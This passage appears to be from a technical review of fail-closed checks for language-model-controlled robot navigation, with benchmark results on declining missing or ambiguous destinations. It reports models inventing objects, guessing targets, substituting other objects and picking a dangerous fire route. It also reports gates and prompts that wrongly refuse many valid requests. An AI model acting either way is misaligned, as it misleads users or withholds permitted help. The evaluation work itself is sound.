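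The experiments give some idea of how reliably the robot judges its own success. In one collection of homes, the robot counted one more success than the simulator did in three of the 20 sets of five runs, though missing simulator measurements may explain some of the difference. A strict check can also prevent a robot from finishing. When Lee and Cho removed the memory that carries evidence from one step to the next, all five runs failed. In one, the robot confirmed the relation while it was still too far from the chair to stop, and had lost the evidence by the next step. They did not test the system without its checking layer, so the results do not show how much that layer contributes.

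In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe SafeGate, a system that checks a command before the robot has a plan. SafeGate can authorise the command, defer it to a person or reject it. They designed it mainly for physical and psychological hazards, but its list of operational hazards includes failures to identify the right object.

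SafeGate begins with a language model, which lists possible hazards and missing facts. It considers the task, the surroundings and the user in turn. The software then tries to match each hazard to a template, written by a person, that states how to prevent it. Finally, a fixed set of rules makes the decision, and the first rule that applies wins:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent.
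2. Defer if it is unclear whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template. A person must then write one, as answering a question is not enough.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing, and ask the user for it.
5. Defer if the model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

If the seminar room has two printers, rule 4 should make the robot ask which one the user wants, but it does so only if the model lists the choice of printer as a missing fact and marks it as critical. If the model misses the second printer, none of the first five rules applies and the command goes ahead. The command would also go ahead if a crash left the list empty, so this kind of gate needs a separate test that the analysis has finished.

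Obi and colleagues used 230 synthetic commands to compare SafeGate with four other systems. Two were language models that made the decision from a single prompt. The other two, SELP and RoboGuard, check commands against constraints and cannot defer.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
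| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate did well on unsafe commands, but there were only 100 of them, so even accepting none would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 3%. The last column matters more for uncertain destinations, and SafeGate did poorly on it. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate resolved some ambiguous commands by reasoning. However, they had defined ambiguous commands as those for which the robot should ask for more information, and SafeGate mostly decided without asking. GPT-4o asked far more often, but it also deferred 48.2% of the safe commands. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o too, and newer models may do better on both counts.

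In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated scenarios. Every scenario was hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have scored the same. SELP, another system in the test, authorised all ten commands that lacked essential information, because it derives its constraints from the wording and "bring the bottle to the person" violates none of them. A request for a printer that does not exist is worded just as harmlessly, so a gate that checks only the wording will miss it.

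### How the destination can change after the check

Even if a gate checks the goal properly, software that runs after the gate may replace that goal with a different one. Designers can easily overlook this because each replacement solves a real problem.

*EMS-Nav* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that divides its map into regions by use, such as the dining area of an open-plan room. A language model searches the map for the requested place and returns no target if the evidence is insufficient, so this step fails closed. The next step is more permissive. Once the model has chosen a target, a robot that cannot reach the endpoint drives to the closest reachable position and stops. If the target is a printer behind a locked door, that position might be in the corridor or in the room on the other side of the wall.

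Yang and colleagues count such a stop as a failure if it is too far from the target. But they count an instruction as successful if the robot gets within 1 metre of the target in any of its permitted attempts. Over 18,628 instructions, the success rate was 44.5% with one attempt and 68.7% with five. Failed attempts before a success do not lower this score, though in a hospital each could be a wrong trip. The success rates also do not separate trips to the wrong place from cases in which the system returned no target, and a gate's designer would need to know how often each happens.

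*EffiNav* (Yin and Ma, 2026) does more to keep the robot moving as it searches an unfamiliar home for an object. A vision-language model picks a promising area in the camera image, then uses the map to check whether it is a good choice. If the model rejects every area, the robot drives to the nearest edge of the explored space, though Yin and Ma report that this is rare. If the robot cannot reach the chosen area, the software gradually enlarges the area, up to a limit, until part of it is reachable. It can also shift the destination slightly into free space.

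These choices are reasonable for exploration, where the robot uses the area only as a place to look from. They become a problem if an engineer reuses the code in a robot that delivers to named places. If the software enlarges the area around a printer until it includes the corridor, the robot can leave a parcel in the corridor and record a successful delivery.

By default, Nav2 can also replace the requested goal with a point a short distance away. One of its path planners, NavFn, has a setting called tolerance, the maximum distance allowed between the requested goal and the end of the path. Nav2's *configuring navfn* gives the default as 0.5 metres. If a made-up goal lies just inside a wall, NavFn may therefore return a path to free floor up to half a metre away instead of an error that would keep the robot still. This hardly matters in an open hall, but beside a thin partition it can put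 the robot in the wrong room.

A second setting, allow_unknown, is also on by default and lets the planner cross parts of the map that the robot has not observed. Both defaults appear in the source code for Nav2's Jazzy release. In the documentation for the newer Lyrical release, allow_unknown is still on, and the sample configuration sets the tolerance to 1 metre.

A robot that works only in a fully surveyed building can run with allow_unknown turned off. Combined with a small tolerance, this setting stops the planner from accepting an invented goal deep in unobserved space. It also prevents exploration and may block useful routes if the map has gaps. A tolerance of zero is usually too strict, since the planner would refuse a goal if a chair stood on the exact spot. It is better to allow a small tolerance and check that the path ends in the same room as the goal.

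Software below the planner can also change the destination. Vu and colleagues could not change their vehicle's controller, which adjusts every requested position to suit its own map of the terrain. Requested positions based on measured distances differed from those based on the model's guesses by a median of 1.47 metres, but the vehicle's stopping positions differed by only 0.15 metres. Removing the system's prediction of the controller's adjustments lowered the score for following instructions from 64.4% to 51.1%, while removing the distance measurements lowered it by only 0.8 points. A gate that checks only the requested position can therefore approve one place while the robot stops at another.

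Hardware engineers have more experience with missing signals. In *OpenPodcar2*, Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) converted a mobility scooter into a self-driving vehicle that uses Nav2. The experimenter holds a trigger, and releasing it cuts power to the drive motor. The control board also cuts the power if it loses its network connection. A brake engages when the motor receives no current. They also replaced the scooter's original motor driver. Zero volts in its control signal meant fast reverse, so the scooter needed extra protection against reversing if the signal failed.

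An empty position message in ROS has x = 0 and y = 0, which is a real place on many maps. If a program crashes and another forwards its empty message, the robot may drive to that point. The software must therefore represent a missing goal with something the planner cannot interpret as a position.

### A fail-closed gate in pseudocode

A simple gate can combine handles, separate permission and expiry dates, so that the robot moves only if the gate issues a permit. This outline has not been tested.

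```
check(words):                              # the gate
    within 3 seconds:
        hits = search_map(words)           # handles, never coordinates
        full = hits that fit every part of the request
        if hits is empty:       return refuse("not on my map", [])
        if full is empty:       return refuse("no exact match", hits)
        if full has 2 or more:  return refuse("several matches", full)
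        return approve(full[0])
    on timeout:                 return refuse("check not finished", [])
    on any error:               return refuse("check not working", [])

approve(place):
    if place has no date, or is too old for its type:
        return refuse("not confirmed recently", [room_of(place)])
    return permit(place, valid for 10 seconds)

refuse(reason, places):
    offer = up to 3 current, reachable entries
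            from places, then from fixed_places
    show reason, offer and "none of these"
    return nothing                         # no permit, so no trip

on user_choice(place):
    start_trip(approve(place))

start_trip(permit):                        # a separate program
    if permit is missing, expired, used or not from the gate:
        stay put
    else:
        path = plan(stored_pose(permit.place),
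                    tolerance = 0.1 m, allow_unknown = false)
        if path exists and ends in the right room:  drive
        else:                                       stay put and report
```

Suppose a user asks for the seminar room's printer. If the map has one recent entry that fits, the gate issues a permit, and start_trip takes the position from the map, so the language model never writes it.

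If a user asks for the printer in the seminar room and the only printer is in the copy room, the gate refuses the request because the location doesn't match, and offers the copy-room printer as an alternative. If the seminar room has two printers, the gate offers both. A designer could let the gate choose when one candidate scores well above the rest, much as Abaza and colleagues do for remembered destinations, but the required margin would be another threshold to test.

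If nobody has confirmed the printer's position recently, the gate substitutes the seminar room, because it will still be there even if the printer has gone. The age limit has to depend on the type of entry. A year might be reasonable for a room, a week for a printer on wheels and a few minutes for a person.

A timeout produces a refusal, so the time limit has to suit the model's speed. In Vu and colleagues' system, a model call and the resulting step took about half a minute. If search_map relied on a model that slow, a three-second limit would make the robot refuse almost every request. The outline lists timeouts on a separate line with their own reason, so a designer can give them a different default from the other no-verdict cases.

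If the search fails, the gate catches the error and does not issue a permit. If the gate itself crashes, it can't handle the error, but the robot still stays put because start_trip is a separate program and has no permit. As with the trigger on the converted scooter, movement depends on a signal that a failed component cannot send. This protection works only if no other program can send goals to the planner.

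The code prevents the robot from starting a trip without a permit, but it cannot ensure that the permit is for the right place. If somebody moved the printer yesterday, its entry still looks recent and the gate approves it. If the user asks for "the copier" and the map label is "printer", the gate may refuse a valid request. Replacing the word match with a learned score, like the one in *SEMANTIC FLIP*, would change how often each error occurs, but an engineer cannot work out either rate by reading the code and has to measure both with requests for missing, duplicated and moved destinations as well as ordinary ones. The navigation tests by Vu and colleagues, Lee and Cho, and Yang and colleagues all used requests that had a target.

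### Building a refusal with alternatives

The reason the robot gives should be specific enough that the user knows what to do next. "My map shows a printer in the copy room, but none in the seminar room" lets the user accept the substitute or correct the map, while "I can't go there" gives the user too little information to do either.

The robot has to check the alternatives as carefully as a goal. Each needs a recent entry in the map and a route that is open now. Otherwise, the user may choose a place because the robot offered it, even though the robot had no good evidence for it either. The descriptions also have to distinguish the options in terms the user knows, such as "the printer by the window" instead of "printer 2". If the map has no similar place, the robot can offer a fixed place where somebody can help, such as the reception desk.

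The list should always include "none of these", because the right place may be missing from it. KnowNo gave its language model a similar option for the same reason. The robot can also offer to go to the seminar room and look for the printer. The user then decides whether the robot searches, whereas exploration software would start searching without asking.

The robot must not start a trip until the user has chosen a destination. If nobody answers within a set time, it should drop the request. The design becomes fail-open again if the robot instead announces the copy room and leaves in ten seconds unless the user objects. The user may not have heard the announcement or may have walked away, so silence does not confirm the destination.

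A designer still has to make the choice when one place is clearly the closest match, because a search that ranks every entry in the map will always put something first, even if the requested place does not exist. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the first is the closest match but is more likely to be wrong than right.

A goal with a high similarity score can also be wrong. The copy-room printer may match the word "printer" perfectly, but its suitability depends on why the user wants a printer. Someone who needs to print a page can use either machine, but someone collecting pages already sent to the seminar room needs the printer there. The map does not record the user's purpose, so a robot that drives to the copy room without asking is guessing. If it asks on arrival, it will get the same answer, but only after making the trip.

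## Benchmarks of whether models decline when the destination is missing or ambiguous

A gate between the model and the planner is worth having only if the model often proposes goals it shouldn't. A benchmark (a fixed set of test requests with a scoring rule) can measure how often this happens if it includes requests a robot should decline. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test models with no separate gate this way, and a fifth tests where models send people in a fire. In two of them, every model declined fewer than half of the requests it should have, unless researchers had prompted or trained it to decline.

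### How often models decline

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models as planners for a robot with a camera and a gripper. Each model received a photograph and an instruction and replied with what it would do. The benchmark has 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets, and the right response to every instruction is to decline or ask a question.

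Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each photograph and named some that were absent. Fixed rules then selected suitable objects, and templates turned them into instructions. If the list was wrong, the benchmark could label a possible request as impossible.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Declined, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 41.3% |
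| Ambiguous referent | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 2.6% |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | Report whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% |
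| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% |

The first two categories are closest to an uncertain destination. "False premise" here covers only requests for something already done. If the only printer were in the copy room, a request for the seminar room's printer would count as a missing referent rather than a false premise.

| Model | All instructions declined | Missing referent | Ambiguous referent |
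|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

Google built Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 for robots, yet it declined less than half as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

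Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each reply as acting or declining, and it matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 replies. Its instructions counted a reply as declining if it proposed a different action or a plan to scan the area for the object first. A robot that announced a different printer and drove there would therefore have scored well despite making a wrong trip.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, obtained similar results with questions about building interiors. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions that a robot can't answer from what it has seen, such as who put a vase on the table, and 1,636 that it can. Annotators wrote the unanswerable questions while watching videos of real rooms, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8% of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5 declined 22.2% and Claude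 Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.0%, while people declined 91.2%.

Models handled ambiguous references poorly in both benchmarks. When several objects in the AbstainEQA videos fitted the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer only 4.4% of the time and no model exceeded 11%, while people declined 88.6% of the time. A robot that relies on such a model would rarely ask which of two printers the user meant.

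### What models do instead of declining

GPT-5.4 acted on 5,289 of the 6,069 instructions. Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each of these failures and sort the descriptions into groups. The largest group was arbitrary target selection (964 cases), in which the model picked one of several plausible objects and proceeded as if the choice were certain. In 702 cases, which they call overconfident grounding, it treated a doubtful object as though the photograph confirmed it. It invented an object in 430 cases, and in 287 it planned to search for a missing object and then continued as if the search would succeed.

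The counts are rough because a model did the sorting, but they suggest which checks a gate should include. Counting the map entries would catch many arbitrary choices, and looking up the object would catch many invented ones. Overconfident grounding is harder to detect because the map may well contain something that resembles the requested object.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a map lookup in *HEAL*. They gave models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, then changed one or the other to create a mismatch. The benchmark has 2,574 altered prompts based on the simulators VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and the study covered 12 models. Each model had to write a formal goal, such as a state that the washing machine should reach. One score was the share of missing objects that still appeared in the goals.

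In the hardest condition, the task stayed the same but the object list came from an unrelated scene. On the VirtualHome tasks, Qwen-14B used 71% of the missing objects, GPT-4o 61%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%. No model exceeded 26% on the BEHAVIOR tasks, which spell out simple moves such as putting a modem under a table. VirtualHome tasks are vaguer, such as "write an email", so the model has to work out which objects it needs. A robot may likewise invent more places when a user asks for "somewhere to print this" than when the user names a room.

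The models were given the whole object list, so better cameras would not have prevented these errors. A short program that compared the goal with the list would have caught all of them, but it would also have rejected some valid goals that were worded differently. When the researchers replaced names on the list with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket", GPT-4o still used 27% of the old names in VirtualHome.

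A lookup also misses errors in which the model substitutes a real object for the missing one. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't on the list, one model turned on the shower. Another reported that there was no cat to pick up, then generated the goal of picking up some trousers. Both objects were real, so these goals contained no hallucination and would pass an existence check. The gate has to compare the goal with the original request as well as with the map.

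Chakraborty and colleagues also told models which objects they had made up and asked for a corrected goal. With the unrelated VirtualHome lists, this reduced the share for Gemma-2-9b from 67% to 35%. Software that returns a rejected goal to the same model should therefore check the second answer as strictly as the first.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models don't reliably decline more often. GPT-5.4 declined 12.9% of the instructions in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% and the smallest version, Nano, declined 12.5%. Size made more difference among the Qwen3-VL models on AbstainEQA, which declined 23.6% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 33.9% with 8 billion and 31.3% with 32 billion.

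More reasoning often made matters worse. Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four reasoning levels:

| Reasoning level | All instructions declined | Missing referent | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Low | 14.8% | 9.4% | 40.9% |
| Medium | 11.6% | 7.0% | 30.1% |
| High | 9.8% | 4.6% | 24.7% |

A little reasoning helped the model detect that the robot lacked a sense it needed, such as smell. But when an object was missing, each increase in reasoning made the model less likely to decline. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to construct plausible plans and workarounds, which would fit the failures they found in GPT-5.4.

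Reasoning also made some other models less likely to decline, though less consistently. On AbstainEQA, the largest Qwen3-VL model declined in 31.3% of cases without reasoning and 21.7% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate barely changed. In HEAL's hardest VirtualHome condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 47% of the missing objects without reasoning and 62% with it. In one user study, however, a reasoning model refused more often.

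Newer model versions aren't reliably more cautious. GPT-5 declined fewer unanswerable questions than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, even without reasoning, used more of HEAL's missing objects than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. An operator who upgrades a robot's model to improve other abilities may therefore get more invented destinations.

### The price of telling a model to decline

The low scores in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* partly reflect the prompt, which told models to describe how they would complete the task and to be "action-oriented", and didn't mention declining. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding a policy that allowed the model to decline raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples as well raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

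The new prompts seem easy to adopt, but the benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so it cannot measure how many valid requests they would block.

AbstainEQA can show how often a system wrongly declines, because half its questions have answers. Wu and colleagues tested a short prompt that permitted abstention and a long one that listed reasons for it. They tried both on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that answers from recorded video, and on HM-EQA, a system that explores a simulated home before answering. The right-hand column below gives the share of answerable questions that each system wrongly declined, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

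| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, usual prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, long prompt | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 76% | 58% |
| HM-EQA, usual prompt | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, long prompt | 99% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined unanswerable questions about 20 percentage points more often than answerable ones, whichever prompt it received. The prompts made it decline more questions of both kinds without making it better at distinguishing them, much as changing a gate's threshold would. With the long prompt, HM-EQA declined almost every question. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its usual prompt declined about 44% of the unanswerable questions and 4% of the answerable ones. The models that Yeke and colleagues prompted are newer and may discriminate better,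 but their test can't show this because it included no feasible requests.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples from the benchmark) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at deciding whether to answer from 59.6% to 86.5%, but the improvement did not depend on seeing the right images. The model still scored 85.9% with random images in their place, and a version without any images scored 86.5%. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question scored 85.9%.

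The fine-tuned model had evidently learned which words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. One likely reason for this pattern is that the answerable questions came from an older dataset, OpenEQA, and the unanswerable ones did not. When the researchers asked the same question about different scenes, fine-tuned models gave the same reply, even though only some of the scenes contained the answer.

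A request for a missing printer is worded like a request for one that is there, so anyone who trains a navigation gate on AbstainEQA's questions needs to test it by keeping the wording fixed and changing the images or map. If the gate's decisions stay the same, it isn't checking the destination.

### Searching a room before reporting that something is missing

A single photograph often can't show that an object is absent, because the object may be hidden, for example behind a door. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a simulated robot to search. The robot moves between fixed viewpoints in scans of real buildings, goes to a named room, looks for an object and finishes by declaring FOUND or NOT-FOUND.

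A language model made the impossible requests by taking feasible ones from an older dataset and replacing the object with a plausible one that the room lacked. For example, a request to turn off the exhaust fan in a laundry room became a request to sit on the stool there. An object detector then searched every view of the room for the new object. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The main test has 1,436 requests in ten buildings that the trained systems had not seen. Half are feasible, and each of these is paired with an impossible request that has the same starting point and room, so a robot can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

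If the robot reaches the right room and gives the right verdict, its main score is the share of the room's objects that came into view, multiplied by a factor for the length of the search. If not, the score is zero. The factor compares the distance the robot covers with that of a reference search, dividing the shorter by the longer. For example, if the reference search is 10 metres and the robot sees 80% of the objects, it scores 0.4 whether it travels 5 metres or 20. A lucky guess from the doorway earns almost nothing, which discourages premature refusals. The formula also seems to penalise a robot that spots the object at once and stops, although a user would be pleased with that result.

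Scores were very low, with the best system at 6.1%. The simpler success rates are easier to interpret:

| System | Reached the right room | Reached it and gave the right verdict | Right verdicts among arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
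| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

DUET is a trained navigation network, and the researchers added the NOT-FOUND option to it. NavGPT and MapGPT use language models to navigate. ROAM, designed by Su and colleagues, uses DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. The last column is the third column divided by the second. Because the requests come in pairs, about half the arrivals should be for feasible requests, so guessing would give roughly 50%. None of the systems did much better than that once it was in the right room.

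Su and colleagues do not report separate rates for claiming to have found a missing object and giving up on one that is there. With GPT-3.5, ROAM gave the wrong verdict on 36% of its arrivals. If half of those arrivals were for feasible requests, it could have wrongly given up on anywhere from 0% to 72% of them. The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on this split, so AbstainEQA's figures are more useful for making that choice, even though most of its tests involve no movement.

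When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly declared an object missing, it had never reached the right room in 55.7% of cases. It failed to recognise the object in another 31.0% and controlled the search poorly in the remaining 13.3%. Most of the false refusals were therefore navigation errors, and the object may have been absent from the room the robot was in. A robot that says which room it searched gives the user a chance to notice that it was the wrong one.

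Vague wording can also change how a robot searches. In a smaller test with 184 questions, Wu and colleagues rewrote clear questions to be unanswerable while keeping the same target object. The robot then reached the target in 61.4% of runs, down from 77.2%, and processed 43% more camera frames. The average path grew by only about 7% because longer and shorter paths partly offset each other. Of 100 successful runs, 44 became longer and 40 became shorter, so the robot sometimes wandered and sometimes stopped early.

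### Choosing the wrong destination in a fire

A model can also choose badly when the right destination is available. In *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a text prompt describes a fire in a building and what lies in front, behind, and to the left and right, and the model picks a direction from a list. A harder version adds that the user's important thesis materials are elsewhere in the building. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times on five models.

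In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67 times, the professor's office, where the documents were, 32 times, and a server room once. The server room was one of the possible answers, but the fire scenario never mentioned it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 chose the exit every time, while GPT-4o chose it 98 times and Llama-3-8b chose it 46 times.

The single server-room answer is the closest to a hallucinated goal, but one answer in 100 is weak evidence of how often this would happen, especially as the test itself supplied the option. The 32 trips to the office are stronger evidence of a problem. A map lookup would not have caught them, because the office was real and only the fire made it a bad goal. All 100 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how consistently a model handles one scenario, not how well it would handle different fires.

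Han and colleagues also tested route planning on grids with unknown cells. On one grid, every route to the goal crossed at least one such cell. The researchers accepted either a route that assumed the cell was passable or a statement that no route existed if it wasn't. GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of runs and reported that there was no route in 27%, so the same model sometimes failed open and sometimes failed closed on the same grid. A designer who wants a consistent policy should set it in the planner, for example with Nav2's allow_unknown setting, rather than leave it to the model.

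### From test scores to a working building

The share of impossible requests in a benchmark, which its designers choose, strongly affects how often a model's refusals are correct. That share is 100% in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* and 50% in AbstainEQA and VLN-NF. About 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals on AbstainEQA were correct. If only one request in 20 were impossible, and the model refused impossible and valid requests at the same rates as before, about 37% of its refusals would be correct and the rest would reject valid requests.

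The share of real requests that a robot should decline is uncertain. Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to write 500 questions about videos of rooms, and judged that 32.4% needed abstention. Su and colleagues cite an older psychology experiment in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven attempts. Neither figure comes from people directing a robot in a building they know. An operator would have to estimate the share for that setting from the robot's own request log.

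Most of these tests also score only text. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* scores a described plan, HEAL a formal goal and the fire test a choice from a list. None of these counts wrong trips, because a wrong answer might not lead to one if a planner found no path to the goal or a user stopped the robot. VLN-NF includes movement, but only in simulation. None of the five gives a model an outdated map, so they provide little evidence about how a model would handle the printer that somebody moved last week.

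The scores also become outdated quickly. HEAL tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ROAM's best score came with GPT-3.5. Even the models tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest. Since newer versions have sometimes declined less often than older ones, an operator can't assume the current ones have improved. Yeke and colleagues also warn that future models may become tuned to their published categories and templates, which would raise scores without making robots safer.

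An operator can avoid some of these problems by adapting VLN-NF's method to the building where the robot works. For each of a few hundred real requests, someone writes a second version that names an object the room doesn't have, and someone else walks round to check that the object is missing. Running both sets through the robot's software gives the current model's rates of wrong goals and false refusals. The operator can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

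## Controlled experiments on what a gate gains and loses

The benchmarks above mostly tested models that had no separate gate. Five studies from 2026 add some kind of check, and their figures show what it stops and its drawbacks. The results vary a lot. One gate wrongly refused about 3% of answerable queries in one test and 48% in another.

### A gate trained on altered questions and altered video

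ReMEmbR and Meta-Memory, which search a robot's video record, return a coordinate even when a query has no answer. *SEMANTIC FLIP* adds a gate to Meta-Memory that can end the search and decline to answer.

Training a gate normally requires examples of unanswerable queries, which few operators have. *SEMANTIC FLIP* creates these examples from answerable queries, using two methods. Q-Flip keeps the video and has a language model rewrite the question, for example by replacing the object's name with a vague word or adding a false premise. V-Flip keeps the question and erases the object from the video. One program picks out the object's name, another finds the object in each frame, and a third paints over it with plausible background.

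A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then turns each question-video pair into a list of numbers. A small network learns from these numbers to separate the original pairs from the altered ones. Training changes only the small network, so the larger model answers questions as before.

The test set, SpaceReject, has 135 answerable and 135 unanswerable queries about three campus videos that the training did not use. Of the unanswerable queries, 68 ask for an object that never appears and 67 ask about something a camera cannot show, such as the temperature of a lab. These are the results, rounded from the reported rates:

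| | Gate declined | Gate let through |
|---|---|---|
| 135 unanswerable queries | 128 | 7 |
| 135 answerable queries | 5 | 130 |

Recall is the share of unanswerable queries that the gate declined, here 128 of 135, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of answerable queries that it let through, 130 of 135. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, 128 of 133. F1 combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correct refusals, divided by that same figure plus the 5 answerable queries the gate declined and the 7 unanswerable ones it let through. This gives 256 / (256 + 5 + 7), or 0.955. The published value is 0.9559.

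F1 does not count the 130 queries that the gate correctly let through, so a useless gate can still score fairly well. A gate that declined all 270 queries would have an F1 of 0.67.

Without the gate, Meta-Memory would have returned a coordinate for all 135 unanswerable queries. If only one request in 20 were unanswerable, at the same rates the gate would stop about 47 bad goals and refuse about 32 valid requests in every 1,000. That is a good trade-off for almost any robot. However, SpaceReject scores only the decision to answer, so the 130 queries that passed may still have led to coordinates many metres from the right place.

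The gate may also rely less on the video than it should. Claude drafted the unanswerable queries, while the answerable ones came from an older dataset, so the two groups may differ in wording. Such differences let a text-only classifier do well on AbstainEQA. On SpaceReject, a gate trained only on altered questions reached an F1 of 0.949, nearly as high as the full version's. One trained only on altered video rejected about 86 of the 135 unanswerable queries and accepted 109 of the answerable ones.

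Altering the video more closely matches the case of a removed printer, because the words stay the same and only the scene changes. A direct test would be to erase objects from the test videos and ask the original questions again.

### The price on harder questions

*SEMANTIC FLIP* also trained a gate on answerable questions from AbstainEQA and altered versions of them, then tested it on 380 other questions from the benchmark, half of them unanswerable. It compared the gate with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model that received only prompts. The last row gives calculated results for a system that always declines.

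| System | Unanswerable declined (of 190) | Answerable let through (of 190) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained gate on a 7B model | 155 | 99 | 0.71 |
| 32B model, general prompt | 170 | 46 | 0.67 |
| 32B model, prompt listing reasons to decline | 181 | 24 | 0.67 |
| The same, told to think step by step | 37 | 178 | 0.31 |
| Always decline | 190 | 0 | 0.67 |

The gate had a recall of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.52, so it caught most of the unanswerable questions but wrongly declined 91 answerable ones. If one request in 20 were impossible, it would stop about 41 bad answers per 1,000 requests and refuse about 455 valid ones. The gate would then be worth using only if a bad answer were more than 11 times as harmful as a false refusal. The first two prompts did little better than declining everything, though their F1 scores don't show this.

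Step-by-step prompting cut the 32B model's recall from 0.95 to 0.20 and raised its specificity from 0.13 to 0.93. F1 fell by more than half, but the average of recall and specificity rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.57. The model answered much more often but was no worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

The gate declined 25 of 36 questions with an ambiguous reference, such as one that could mean any of several chairs. The models in the previous section, which had no gate, did far worse. But the gate also declined almost half of all answerable questions, so it would have declined many ambiguous ones by chance.

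A higher threshold would have suited many operators better. In a repeat of the experiment, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 let through 41 more answerable questions but produced 12 fewer correct refusals. If answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, the lower threshold is better only if answering an unanswerable question is more than 3.4 times as harmful as refusing an answerable one. If one question in 20 is unanswerable, answering one must be 65 times as harmful.

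*SEMANTIC FLIP* accurately describes F1 as largely insensitive to the threshold, but specificity almost doubled, from 0.34 to 0.67, between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. An operator who looked only at F1 would miss a large change in how often the robot refuses people.

### Before, during or after the search

A gate for Meta-Memory can sit in three places. It can check the question and the five closest memories before the search begins. It can be one of the tools that the system may use during the search. Or it can check the final coordinate before the robot moves. *SEMANTIC FLIP* compared these positions on SpaceReject by prompting a language model, Qwen3-8B, to do the checking:

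| Position of the check | Unanswerable declined (of 135) | Answerable let through (of 135) | Time for all 270 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 135 | 75 | 16 minutes |
| During the search | 130 | 107 | 1.3 hours |
| After the search | 130 | 53 | 5.4 hours |

The middle position did best, and the paper adopts it for the trained gate. But this comparison did not use the trained gate, and the ranking depends on the checker's input. When a vision-language model did the checking with the retrieved images, the late check let through 82 answerable queries and the middle check 79, with nearly equal recall. The paper attributes the late check's poor result to rejecting too few queries, but the table shows that it rejected far too many.

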